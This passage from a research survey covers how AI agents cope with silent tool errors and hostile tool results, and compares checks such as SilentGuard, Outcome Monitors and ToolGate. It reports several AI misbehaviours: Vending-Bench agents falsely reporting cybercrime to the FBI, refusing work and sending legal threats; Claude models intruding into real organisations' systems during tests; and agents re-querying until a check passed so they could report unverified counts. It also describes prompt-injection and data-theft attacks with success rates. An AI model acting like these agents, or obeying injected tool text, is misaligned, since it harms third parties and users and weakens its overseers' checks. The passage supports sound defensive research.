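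An attacker who can corrupt ten results would choose the ten payments, for a loss of $100,000. The tool would still be wrong 1% of the time, the same rate as when its errors are accidental.

Testing is also less informative about attacks than about random faults. If a tool with random faults returns correct results in 100 test calls, its error rate is probably below about 3%, because a tool with a 3% error rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). A hostile tool can return correct values until the test is over, so passing the same test is little evidence that its later results will be correct.

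A measured detection rate stays accurate longer for faults than for attacks. If a check catches 80% of stale results in a representative sample, it should keep catching about 80% until the services change. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used fixed attacks from public benchmarks to evaluate fifteen programs that screen tool results for attacks. An attacker who targeted a particular program would get past it more often, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

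Faults are sometimes more likely when more is at stake. A busy service is more likely to cut replies short or fall behind on updates, and an online shop is busiest during a sale, when its stock counts matter most.

### Faults without malice

Engineers who study dependable systems have long treated malice as one of several properties of a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) gives the standard classification, which sorts faults by properties that include whether they persist, whether someone introduced them deliberately, and whether that person meant harm.

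People sometimes introduce faults deliberately but without malice, usually as a trade-off. For example, an API may ignore unknown parameters to keep other programs working. When a search index loses entries, the fault is neither deliberate nor malicious.

The same classification separates failures that a system signals from those it doesn't, which is close to the distinction between explicit failures and silent errors. An attack and an accident can therefore look identical to the agent, including in how long the problem lasts and whether an error message appears. The difference is whether someone caused the problem on purpose, which the data doesn't show.

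### Filters that look for instructions

Much of the research on attacks against agents concerns prompt injection, in which someone places text in a tool result that the model takes as an instruction. A common defence is a detector, a small classifier that screens each tool result and removes any that seem to contain such text. An outdated stock count contains no instruction for the detector to find. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges. They had to decide whether a tool result was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, and the correct answer for a stale value is no.

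*AgentCheck* tested a filter of this kind on ordinary faults. It ran an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B through 120 scenarios in three groups of 40, first with no protection and then with one protection at a time. The table shows how many scenarios the agent passed in each group, summed from the results for individual fault types.

| Scenarios | No protection | Retries | Structure check | Injection filter |
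|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and renamed fields | 21 | 40 | 22 | 25 |
| Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data | 14 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Attacks | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Retries solved every scenario in the first group, but no single protection did much for bad data. The filter could barely improve the results on attacks, because the agent already passed all ten injection scenarios without it. The agent failed three other attacks, which tried to make it send user data to an outside address, and none of the protections addressed this. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since two runs of the unprotected agent differed by up to three scenarios out of ten for a single type of fault.

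Like a stale result, an attack can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Someone who wants an agent to overpay can supply a false price, and a filter for commands would miss it just as it would miss an outdated price.

### Repairs that depend on an honest owner

The owner of a broken tool usually wants it to work. A developer who finds a fault can report it, and the owner can correct the data or change the interface to make the error visible. For example, Dip and colleagues recommend that API builders reject unknown parameters and indicate when a page has been cut short.

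These changes help because the agent can trust the extra information. If an honest service adds a row count, the agent can detect missing rows, but a hostile service could return half the rows with a false count that matches them. The same applies to timestamps, lists of applied filters, and a service's promise not to carry out a payment twice.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that warns an agent when a tool result looks inconsistent. The paper explicitly assumes that errors are not malicious and leaves hostile tools out of scope. Each warning lists tools the agent could call next, including the one that just returned the suspect result. Calling that tool again is sensible if it might work on the next try, but could do harm if someone hostile controls it.

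Nobody can fix a fault that hasn't been noticed, and logs help only if something prompts the developer to read them. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a report on one production system where people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

A tool with an honest owner can also return hostile data. In one of Liu's tests, the attack was in a product's name, which the seller would write on a real marketplace, and the database returned the name exactly as stored. The owner of such a marketplace would want to remove the text, so reporting it makes sense even though the cause is an attack.

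### Voting among several sources

Asking several sources and taking the majority answer is an old protection against faults. Suppose an agent consults three travel sites, each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that two or more are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single site. The vote itself goes wrong slightly less often, because two wrong sites may give different values and leave no majority.

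If all three sites copy one airline database that is wrong 10% of the time, and add no errors of their own, the figure returns to 10%. Real sources often lie somewhere between these extremes, with some errors in common and some of their own. Let $s$ be the probability that the shared database is wrong, in which case all three sites are wrong, and $e$ the probability that a site makes an error of its own when the database is right. Then

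$$P(\text{two or more wrong}) = s + (1-s)(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

In each row of the table, $e$ has the value that keeps every site wrong 10% of the time overall.

| Shared database is wrong | Two or more sites are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% |

Checking more sites helps only with errors the sites don't share. With five independent sites, the probability that a majority is wrong falls to 0.9%. If the sites all rely on a database that is wrong 5% of the time, adding more sites can't bring that probability below 5%.

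An attacker who controls two of the three sites wins every vote. An attacker who controls only one can still win some votes by seeing the other answers first. At least one of the two honest sites will be wrong 19% of the time ($1 - 0.9^2$), and the attacker can then repeat that site's mistake to create a false majority. A site that was always wrong by accident would rarely create one, because its wrong value would seldom match another site's.

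### A theory that ignores intent

Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied the worst case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by sending messages, but some may be traitors who tell different generals different things. The traitors stand for faulty computers, and the theory allows a faulty computer to do anything, whether the cause is a loose wire or a saboteur.

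Without signed messages, it takes at least $3m + 1$ generals to guarantee agreement when $m$ of them are traitors, so three aren't enough if even one is a traitor. If one lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat, the first can't tell whether the commander gave conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying.

A single agent that collects every answer itself, such as one comparing travel sites, can outvote $m$ bad sources if it has $2m + 1$ sources in total, so three are enough if one is bad. A team of agents that report to one another needs four members to tolerate one faulty member, unless they can sign their messages.

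Under the theory, a system that tolerates arbitrary behaviour handles both faults and attacks, but only while no more than $m$ members are faulty. The cause still matters because it affects how likely the system is to stay within that limit. If four agents each malfunction independently 1% of the time, two or more malfunction together only about 0.06% of the time. An attacker who finds a weakness in one model can use it against all four agents if they run on that model. A bug in shared software can also affect all four, so accidental faults must be independent for the low figure to apply.

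Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. If the commander is wrong and sends everyone the same order, the loyal generals will all follow it.

### When a fault and an attack look alike

Some accidental errors pass the same checks that an attacker would try to pass. SilentGuard, a system by Dip and colleagues, tests whether an API's counts are consistent with one another. Suppose a catalogue has 400 records, of which 60 meet a condition. If the API reports 90 that meet it and 340 that don't, the sum of 430 reveals a fault. If it reports 90 and 310, the wrong counts sum to 400 and pass the check. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that an API designed with knowledge of the check can pass it this way, which they call "the consistent lie".

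An API that nobody has tampered with can produce the same pattern by accident. In one of the faults Dip and colleagues tested, the catalogue matched word stems, so a filter for one word also counted records with related words. This moved records from one side of the condition to the other without changing the total. In 36 tasks with this fault, the check never raised an alarm, and 32 of the counts were wrong. Across six types of fault that they wrote after finishing the system, 53 of 216 counts were still wrong, all because of faults the check couldn't detect. An attacker can pass the check every time, with whatever value serves the attack.

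Attackers can also imitate faults. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a collection of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, includes a category in which a malicious tool falsely reports an ordinary error. A subtler attacker could return last week's price, which would look exactly like a value from an old cache. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a wrong result is harmless just because it looks like a common malfunction. Before taking an expensive or irreversible action, it needs independent evidence, whatever the suspected cause.

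Fault injection resembles an attack because the experimenter chooses the error. In their search test, Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from every result, which an accidental fault would rarely do. Such tests show how agents respond to well-chosen wrong values, but they may overstate how often an ordinary malfunction would mislead them.

### Agents tested on both kinds

Few studies test the same agents on both faults and attacks. *AgentCheck* ran five agents through its 120 scenarios without any protection. The table shows how many of the 40 scenarios in each group each agent passed.

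| Agent | Errors and renamed fields | Bad data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first setup | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second setup | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 |

Overall, the agents passed 92% of the attack scenarios and 48% of those with bad data, but the rules for passing differed. An agent could pass most attack scenarios by not doing something, such as following a hidden instruction. To pass a scenario with bad data, it had to point out the problem.

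Ten of the attack scenarios contained an invented fact and no instruction, which makes them similar to ordinary bad data. The agents passed 98% of these. They couldn't tell that the false fact was supposed to come from an attacker, so the scenarios or the scoring must explain the higher rate. The figures also don't show that attacks are a minor problem. *AgentCheck* cites another benchmark, MCPTox, in which attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent.

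Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, also tested both kinds of problem, on nine models. In one experiment they gave an agent a history that ended with a faulty tool call, such as one with a wrong parameter value, and measured how much less often it completed the task. In another they placed an attack in a tool's response. Each attack tried to obtain the user's data, replace the task, or change the wording of the answer. The table shows six of the models.

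| Model | Fall in completion after a wrong value (points) | Data theft succeeds | Task replacement succeeds | Changed answer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.6 | 93.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.0 | 77.8% | 16.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 98.8% | 37.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6 | 89.7% | 31.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 81.5% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 86.0% | 26.0% | 34.7% |

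In both the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model resisted the first two kinds of attack better but the third kind worse. It handled a wrong parameter value only slightly better. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more closely are also easier to mislead with text that looks like a normal request.

Across the nine models, the fall in completion has a rank correlation of 0.70 with the success of task replacement, 0.05 with data theft and −0.55 with changed answers (calculated from the published scores). Nine models are too few for firm conclusions, but these results don't suggest that any single trait protects an agent against everything. The models are also old. The faulty calls are the agent's own mistakes, so the experiment doesn't cover tools that return wrong values for correct requests.

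The harm from an attack may also fall outside the task. GPT-4o gave up the user's data in 86.0% of those attacks, yet it completed the task only 2.4 percentage points less often. A test that measures only whether the agent finished the task would miss almost all of that harm. But a wrong value from a faulty tool usually does harm through the answer or action that depends on it.

### Mistaking a malfunction for an attack

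An agent or the detectors guarding it can also flag an attack when there is none. Liu measured how often detectors do this by replaying the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks. Nobody had tampered with the results, so any alarm was false.

On one set, AgentDojo, a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless results. It would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because one alarm is enough to block a task. The tasks averaged about 3.5 tool results each. If alarms were independent, the share of tasks blocked would be

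$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{3.5} \approx 0.71$$

which is close to the measured rate. Another detector, PIGuard, would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave its highest possible danger score to the message "Password updated."

The same ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a developer who tested it on ordinary text wouldn't have expected the problem. But a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo results, and it caught 82.2% of the attacks in the main AgentDojo test when Liu set it to allow at most 1% false alarms.

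Security teams outside agent systems also have difficulty telling harmless activity from attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) notes that false alarms in live systems mostly come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as a nightly backup that reads large amounts of data.

Researchers can also confuse these failures with attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited a test of defences in which many harmless tasks referred to files that didn't exist. The tools correctly returned "file not found", but the test counted the failed tasks as legitimate work that the defence had blocked. The rate of work recorded as blocked was high even with no defence in place, which made the mistake visible. In the same test, 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent, but the test still counted those trials as attacks.

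*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, provides some of the clearest cases of this mistake. Agents often assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of its expected delivery date, when it might arrive later that day. Their attempts to restock the machine then failed with an error, a problem they could have solved by waiting a few hours.

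In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an error as a system failure and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the normal fee of $2 a day, the agent took this for theft and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. It then refused to go on, although it still had $476 of its original $500. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. It sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. These models are old and each had only five runs, so we can't infer from these cases how often such failures happen today.

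### Mistaking a test for reality, or reality for a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may dismiss correct information. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model often believes it is in an evaluation when it isn't and assumes that everything around it is invented. A model in that state could reject an accurate search result as part of the fiction, and calling the tool again would probably not change that.

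The opposite mistake can harm other people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error in the outside environments left the internet reachable. Anthropic found the three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs.

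These were intrusions for the organisations, although the false description of the environment was an accident. The models later received evidence against that description. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

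## Checks run by the software around the model

Agents often report a wrong value even after they have questioned it. A harness can prevent this by testing each tool result before the model reads it and withholding any result that fails. SilentGuard, the system by Dip and colleagues, does this without calling a second model.

### How SilentGuard handles a result

SilentGuard processes each tool result in up to three steps:

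1. The harness tests the result. If it passes, the agent receives it unchanged.
2. If the result fails, the harness sends the same call once more. If the new result passes, the agent receives that one.
3. If the new result also fails, the harness either withholds the value or shows it with a warning, depending on how certain the failed check is.

The most reliable checks test an invariant, a condition that results from any correctly working tool must meet. For example, a search for Canadian customers should return only Canadian customers. When a result breaks an invariant, the harness withholds the value from the model.

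Other checks test patterns that software has found in earlier, correct results. If every price so far has been above zero, a price of zero looks suspicious, but the item may really be free. Dip and colleagues estimate the chance of such a false alarm as

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

where $n$ is the number of correct results in which the pattern held. The harness withholds a value only if this estimate is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 examples. No learned pattern in their tests had more than 52, so SilentGuard only warned about those.

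For questions that ask for a count, the harness also checks the agent's final answer and accepts only a count that has passed a check. It rejects any other number up to twice, then answers that the count cannot be determined.

### The count identity

SilentGuard's main invariant concerns filtered counts. Let $N$ be the number of records that an API reports for a query. The records that meet conditions $G$ and $C$, plus those that meet $G$ but not $C$, must add up to all the records that meet $G$:

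$$N(G \land C) + N(G \land \neg C) = N(G)$$

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples have passed quality control. Of the 120 tumour samples, 45 have passed, but the catalogue's API ignores the quality filter and returns 120. The harness then sends two more queries, one for tumour samples that have not passed and one for all tumour samples, and the API returns 120 to both. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 240, so at least one of the three must be wrong. A working API would have returned 45, 75 and 120.

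The harness has to repeat this test for every condition in the query. Suppose the API ignores the tumour filter, and 150 of the catalogue's 400 samples have passed quality control. If the harness tests only the quality condition, it gets 150 samples that passed, 250 that didn't and 400 in total, so the counts add up and the fault goes unnoticed. If it also tests the tumour condition, it gets 150 tumour samples, 150 other samples and 150 in total, which don't add up. In a run without a model, testing only the last condition caught 88.0% of faulty results, and testing every condition caught 97.2%. In the remaining 2.8%, the fault didn't change the count.

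The identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If 5 of the 120 tumour samples have no quality result, the API might correctly report 45 that passed and 70 that didn't, and the check would raise a false alarm because these add up to only 115. The identity can also fail if someone adds a record between two queries. It held in all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, a small sample.

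SilentGuard applies an idea from software testing while the agent is working. When developers don't know the right answer to any one question, they check that a program's answers to related questions agree. The Monitor at Carnegie Mellon could only recalculate a total from rows the agent already had, whereas SilentGuard gets new evidence from each extra query.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

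Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard with seven open-weight models on 36 counting questions about an artificial catalogue of 400 records. The catalogue returned only a count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. It had one of six persistent faults at a time, such as dropping a filter, treating "and" as "or", or never reporting more than five records.

To find out what makes a check effective, they varied what the harness did with the evidence. The first three columns show the results when there were faults, and the last shows how often agents answered correctly when the catalogue worked.

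| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Urged caution and permitted abstention | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warned about a failed check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned and permitted abstention | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Accepted only checked counts, but showed failed ones | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
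| Withheld failed counts (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A warning alone hardly helped. The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on working tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave the number. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" helped a lot, but only when the harness also supplied evidence of a fault. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, compared with at most 4% for any model with SilentGuard.

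Another experiment shows why both evidence and enforcement matter. A second language model judged each count, with or without the results of the harness's extra queries. The harness either treated the verdict as advice to the agent or enforced it by blocking the count.

| | Judge advises | Judge's verdict blocks the count |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| With the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

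Blocking achieved little without the extra queries because the judge could not tell that a plausible count was wrong. With the queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault, but when it could only advise, agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

Hiding the failed value also mattered. When the harness rejected unchecked answers but left the failed count visible, agents tended to keep querying until another query passed the check, then report that query's count. This accounted for about half of the 266 wrong answers in that version, compared with 13 of the 52 under SilentGuard.

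### Stronger models

Three newer models from OpenAI also reported wrong counts. The table gives the share of wrong answers under faults, and the last row gives the three models' average accuracy when the catalogue worked.

| | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
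| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |
| Correct without a fault | 92.1% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 98.1% |

Sol made the most errors without a guard but responded best to warnings. The warning did not reduce Luna's errors, so a developer who tested it only on Sol might wrongly conclude that it was enough. Accuracy on working tasks was also lower with warnings, for reasons that remain unclear.

When Dip and colleagues told the three models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on working tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The researchers suggest that the models mostly refused to answer. The tests ran on an internal platform at Genentech, the biotechnology company where the researchers work, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs.

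### Tests on real services

An artificial catalogue with a persistent fault can't give the right count, so abstaining is often the best an agent can do. In the tests on nine live research APIs, however, the APIs worked and only the documentation contained a wrong filter name, so an agent that found the right name could still answer correctly.

With the seven open models, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. With the three GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%. Almost all the benefit came from a simple check that compares each parameter name with the API's published list and rejects unknown names before the request is sent. When this was the only check used, 21.0% of the open models' answers were wrong. Its error message lists the allowed parameters, which probably explains why the agents could often correct the query.

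The list of parameters helps less when the filter goes inside a search term, as with `human[orgn]` on the NCBI gene database. Even with the list, agents gave wrong counts in 57% of runs on NCBI, compared with none on ChEMBL and iNaturalist, where the list includes the right parameter.

Checking parameter names also doesn't catch a wrong value for a valid parameter. Dip and colleagues changed the date format in iNaturalist's documentation, so the API ignored the dates that agents sent. When the harness checked only parameter names, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard also repeats a query with a different filter value and, if the count doesn't change, concludes that the filter had no effect. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct. In the remaining cases, the agents gave no count. Four of the seven wrong answers passed the check because the live total changed slightly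 between queries, which made the filter appear to work.

### Sending every call twice

Blind retry needs no check. Dip and colleagues compared it with SilentGuard on Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze benchmark, using silent errors that lasted one call, two calls or the whole run. All three versions in the table gave the agent a checklist and warned about broken patterns. The figures are the share of tasks that seven open models completed.

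| Duration of the fault | No automatic retry | Blind retry | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 39.9% | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| Two calls | 32.5% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Every call | 25.6% | 27.0% | 24.4% |

Blind retry did best on short faults because it repeated even calls whose results looked normal. SilentGuard repeats a call only after a failed check, and ToolMaze allows only learned checks, which miss many errors. Dip and colleagues had predicted that SilentGuard would at least match blind retry on the two-call fault.

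When a fault persisted, retrying left 74.4% of answers wrong in the artificial catalogue and 89.5% wrong on the live APIs, almost the same as with no guard.

### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by not answering. Under the six faults in the catalogue, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

Much of this loss probably comes from a single fault, in which the API ignored the word "not". The agents' own queries rarely used "not", so they were wrong only 6.2% of the time under this fault. But the harness's extra queries need it. In the tumour example, the API would correctly report that 45 samples had passed, then wrongly report that 45 had not. These add up to 90 instead of the total of 120, so SilentGuard would withhold the correct 45. A mismatch shows that one of the counts is wrong, but not which one.

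SilentGuard did less well on the six faults that Dip and colleagues added later. In the 216 tasks with those faults, which the harness ran without a model, SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also reduced correct counts from 38.9% to 19.0%.

A version of the harness with automatic repair recalculated the count through other queries instead of withholding it, and returned the new value if that value passed its own check. On the six original faults, agents with this version were correct in 57.3% of runs and wrong in 3.0%. On the new faults, the harness returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and it labelled 49 of the wrong counts as verified.

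Automatic repair sometimes made results worse. When part of the database was too slow to reply, repair raised the number of wrong counts from 20 to 34 out of 36. When the API skipped records while moving between pages, repair returned the right count in all 36 tasks, and SilentGuard withheld all 36. Someone deciding whether to use automatic repair would need to know which faults to expect.

### Risk and coverage

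A system that never answers also never gives a wrong answer, so a fair comparison needs two measures. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a fraction $f$ of runs has a fault. Let $c_1$ and $w_1$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers with a fault, and $c_0$ and $w_0$ the shares without one. Then

$$\text{coverage} = f(c_1 + w_1) + (1-f)(c_0 + w_0)$$

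$$\text{risk} = \frac{f w_1 + (1-f)w_0}{\text{coverage}}$$

Dip and colleagues calculated both from their results on the artificial catalogue. If a quarter of runs have a fault, the figures are:

| Method | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% |
| Judge that only advises | 91% | 24.0% |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% |

For 1,000 questions, an agent with no guard would give about 679 correct answers and 221 wrong ones. With SilentGuard, it would give about 648 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, or about 31 fewer correct answers and 199 fewer wrong ones. The table covers only the original faults, so it overstates how well both SilentGuard and automatic repair perform.

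Whether this is a good exchange depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong one costs $\lambda$. Under faults, SilentGuard is the better choice when

$$\lambda > \frac{\text{correct answers lost}}{\text{wrong answers avoided}}$$

On the original faults, SilentGuard is better than no guard if a wrong answer does more than about 0.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This threshold is (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7). On the new faults, it is about 0.5. Compared with automatic repair, the threshold is about 44 on the original faults but only 0.8 on the new ones.

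These thresholds don't account for the time and tokens that the extra queries use. With SilentGuard, a run with a fault took an average of 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens. The version with a judge took 47.2 seconds.

### Warnings that name another tool

Panthi and Abdelfattah let the agent decide what to do about a suspicious result. Their Outcome Monitors, published in August 2026, learn rules from fault-free runs, for example that a field is always positive, that a status is always one of a few words, or that one number is always a fixed multiple of another. From 400 fault-free ToolMaze runs, the software found 15,041 such rules in under two seconds, without calling a model.

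When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the value in place and adds a note with the broken rule and a list of tools to try next. The agent can ignore the note.

On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent errors, the notes raised the share of completed runs from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 completed tasks to 20. After a note, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time and repeated the same call 14.0% of the time.

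The list of tools seems to be the useful part. In a separate test, a note without the list did no better than no note, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Explaining exactly what was wrong made no detectable difference. Dip and colleagues found something similar. With a plain warning, 70.1% of answers were wrong, compared with 37.2% when the warning also named recovery tools. Most of that improvement came from agents that gave no count.

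Learned rules detect only the faults they describe. In an audit on ToolMaze, the monitor flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of correct ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested it on faults based on real production incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the rules, and it detected about 46%. It caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary text. The notes didn't increase task completion in that test, partly because agents completed about two-thirds of the tasks without them.

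A wrong count is hard for such rules to detect because it is usually an ordinary positive number. When Dip and colleagues ran Outcome Monitors on their catalogue, the rules raised an alarm in only 3.5% of runs with a fault, compared with 6.2% of runs without one. Agents still gave wrong counts 72.2% of the time.

The notes can also distract an agent when nothing is wrong. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, agents completed the same number of tasks with and without the monitor, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it. The 95% interval allows for a loss of up to 5.26 points on working tasks and a gain as small as 11.25 points on faulty ones. If both pessimistic values were correct, the monitor would do more good than harm only when faults affect at least

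$$\frac{5.26}{5.26 + 11.25} \approx 32\%$$

of tasks. At the estimated values, there is no loss at any fault rate.

### Contracts for each tool

*ToolGate*, a system by Yanming Liu and colleagues, goes further than SilentGuard in restricting the model. (It is unrelated to the image study of the same name.) It keeps a record $S$ of trusted facts and gives each tool $t$ a contract:

$$\{P\}\; t\; \{Q\}$$

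The agent can call the tool only if the trusted facts satisfy the precondition $P$. For example, a refund tool might require a confirmed order number. After the call, the software adds the result to the trusted facts only if it satisfies the postcondition $Q$, and otherwise discards the whole result. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a method for proving that programs are correct.

On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tools, GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 57.0% with the full system. The rate fell to 52.5% without preconditions, which check calls, to 46.2% without postconditions, which check results, and to 37.6% without either. Checking results therefore seems to matter more than checking calls, at least in these tasks.

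The contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% after it returned a result. More than half of the rejected results were empty. Rejecting empty results prevents the agent from treating a failed search as proof that nothing exists, but it could also remove a correct answer when no records match.

These experiments used ordinary tasks without injected silent errors, so they don't show how many plausible wrong values the contracts would catch. A postcondition that requires a positive whole number would accept the count of 120 tumour samples. To reject it, the postcondition would have to compare the count with something else, such as the result of another query.

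### Who should decide

The main argument for leaving the decision to the model is that the harness has less information about the task. It can detect that a result is inconsistent but may be unable to determine whether the value matters or whether another source would do. A model that receives both the value and a warning can take this into account. Panthi and Abdelfattah also note that a false alarm in their system only adds text, whereas a harness that withholds values can remove a correct one and leave the agent with nothing.

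The argument for warning an agent about a suspect result, rather than withholding it, is strongest when the check is unreliable and the agent has another way to reach the answer. Both were true of ToolMaze, and agents often made good use of the list of tools. Dip and colleagues tested both approaches on 80 ToolMaze tasks. Agents completed 32.1% of the tasks when results that failed a learned check were withheld, and 33.5% when the harness only warned about them. That difference is too small to show which approach is better, but it gives no reason to withhold results.

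The argument for letting the software decide instead of the model is that models often don't act on good evidence. Agents in the catalogue tests reported counts that a check had just shown to be suspect, and agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments adopted search results labelled as unreliable. A warning's effectiveness also depends on the model, so a developer who switches models may lose the protection without noticing.

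Enforcement makes more sense for actions that an agent can't undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes software that reads the current state before an agent makes a change, such as cancelling a booking, and blocks the change if the organisation's policy forbids it. If the software wrongly allows a cancellation, the passenger may lose the seat, which is worse than the delay caused by wrongly blocking one.

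SilentGuard combines the two approaches by withholding values after an exact check and warning after a learned one. This seems reasonable, provided the exact check really is exact for the API being used. A developer should confirm this on live queries first, especially if some records have missing values.

### What tool builders can do

Many of these checks are needed only because tools leave out information that their builders could easily provide. A tool can reject unknown parameters, mark shortened pages, and include the time its data was current and the total number of matching records.

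The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, supports some of these checks. The table summarises *Tools* (2026), the page on tools in the protocol's specification dated 28 July 2026.

| What the agent needs to know | What the specification provides |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool recognises every parameter | The builder can forbid unknown parameters in the tool's schema |
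| Whether the call failed | An `isError` flag with a message for the model |
| How old the data is | An optional `lastModified` time |
| Whether any records are missing | No standard field, but the builder can define one |

Servers must validate the input to every tool, but what this catches depends on how strict the schema is. A schema accepts unknown parameters unless it contains `"additionalProperties": false`. The page recommends this setting for tools that take no parameters, but its weather example, which takes a location, omits it. A call to that tool with a misspelled optional parameter would still satisfy the schema.

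The specification is clearer about reporting errors. A tool that receives a date in the wrong format should return a message explaining the problem, which the client should pass to the model. Expired data should be reported the same way. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping cart between calls now gives the model an identifier to send back. An error saying that the cart has expired prevents the agent from mistaking a lost cart for an empty one.

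Missing records remain a problem. The page shows a marker for further pages and an expiry time in the reply that lists the available tools, but neither is a standard part of the data a tool returns. Tool results have a `resultType` field that can be `complete`, but this means only that the call has finished and needs no more input from the user, so a reply with half of the sales rows would also be marked `complete`.

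Builders can fill this gap with an output schema, which defines the fields that a result must contain. A sales tool could require these fields alongside its rows:

```json
{
  "rows_returned": 5,
  "rows_total": 10,
  "data_as_of": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The harness could compare the number of rows returned with `rows_total` and fetch any missing rows before the agent adds up the revenue. Servers that provide an output schema must follow it, and clients should check results against it. This check covers only the form of the result, so the builder still has to make sure that `rows_total` counts the full set of records and that `data_as_of` gives the age of the data rather than the time of the reply.

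## Teaching agents how far to trust a tool

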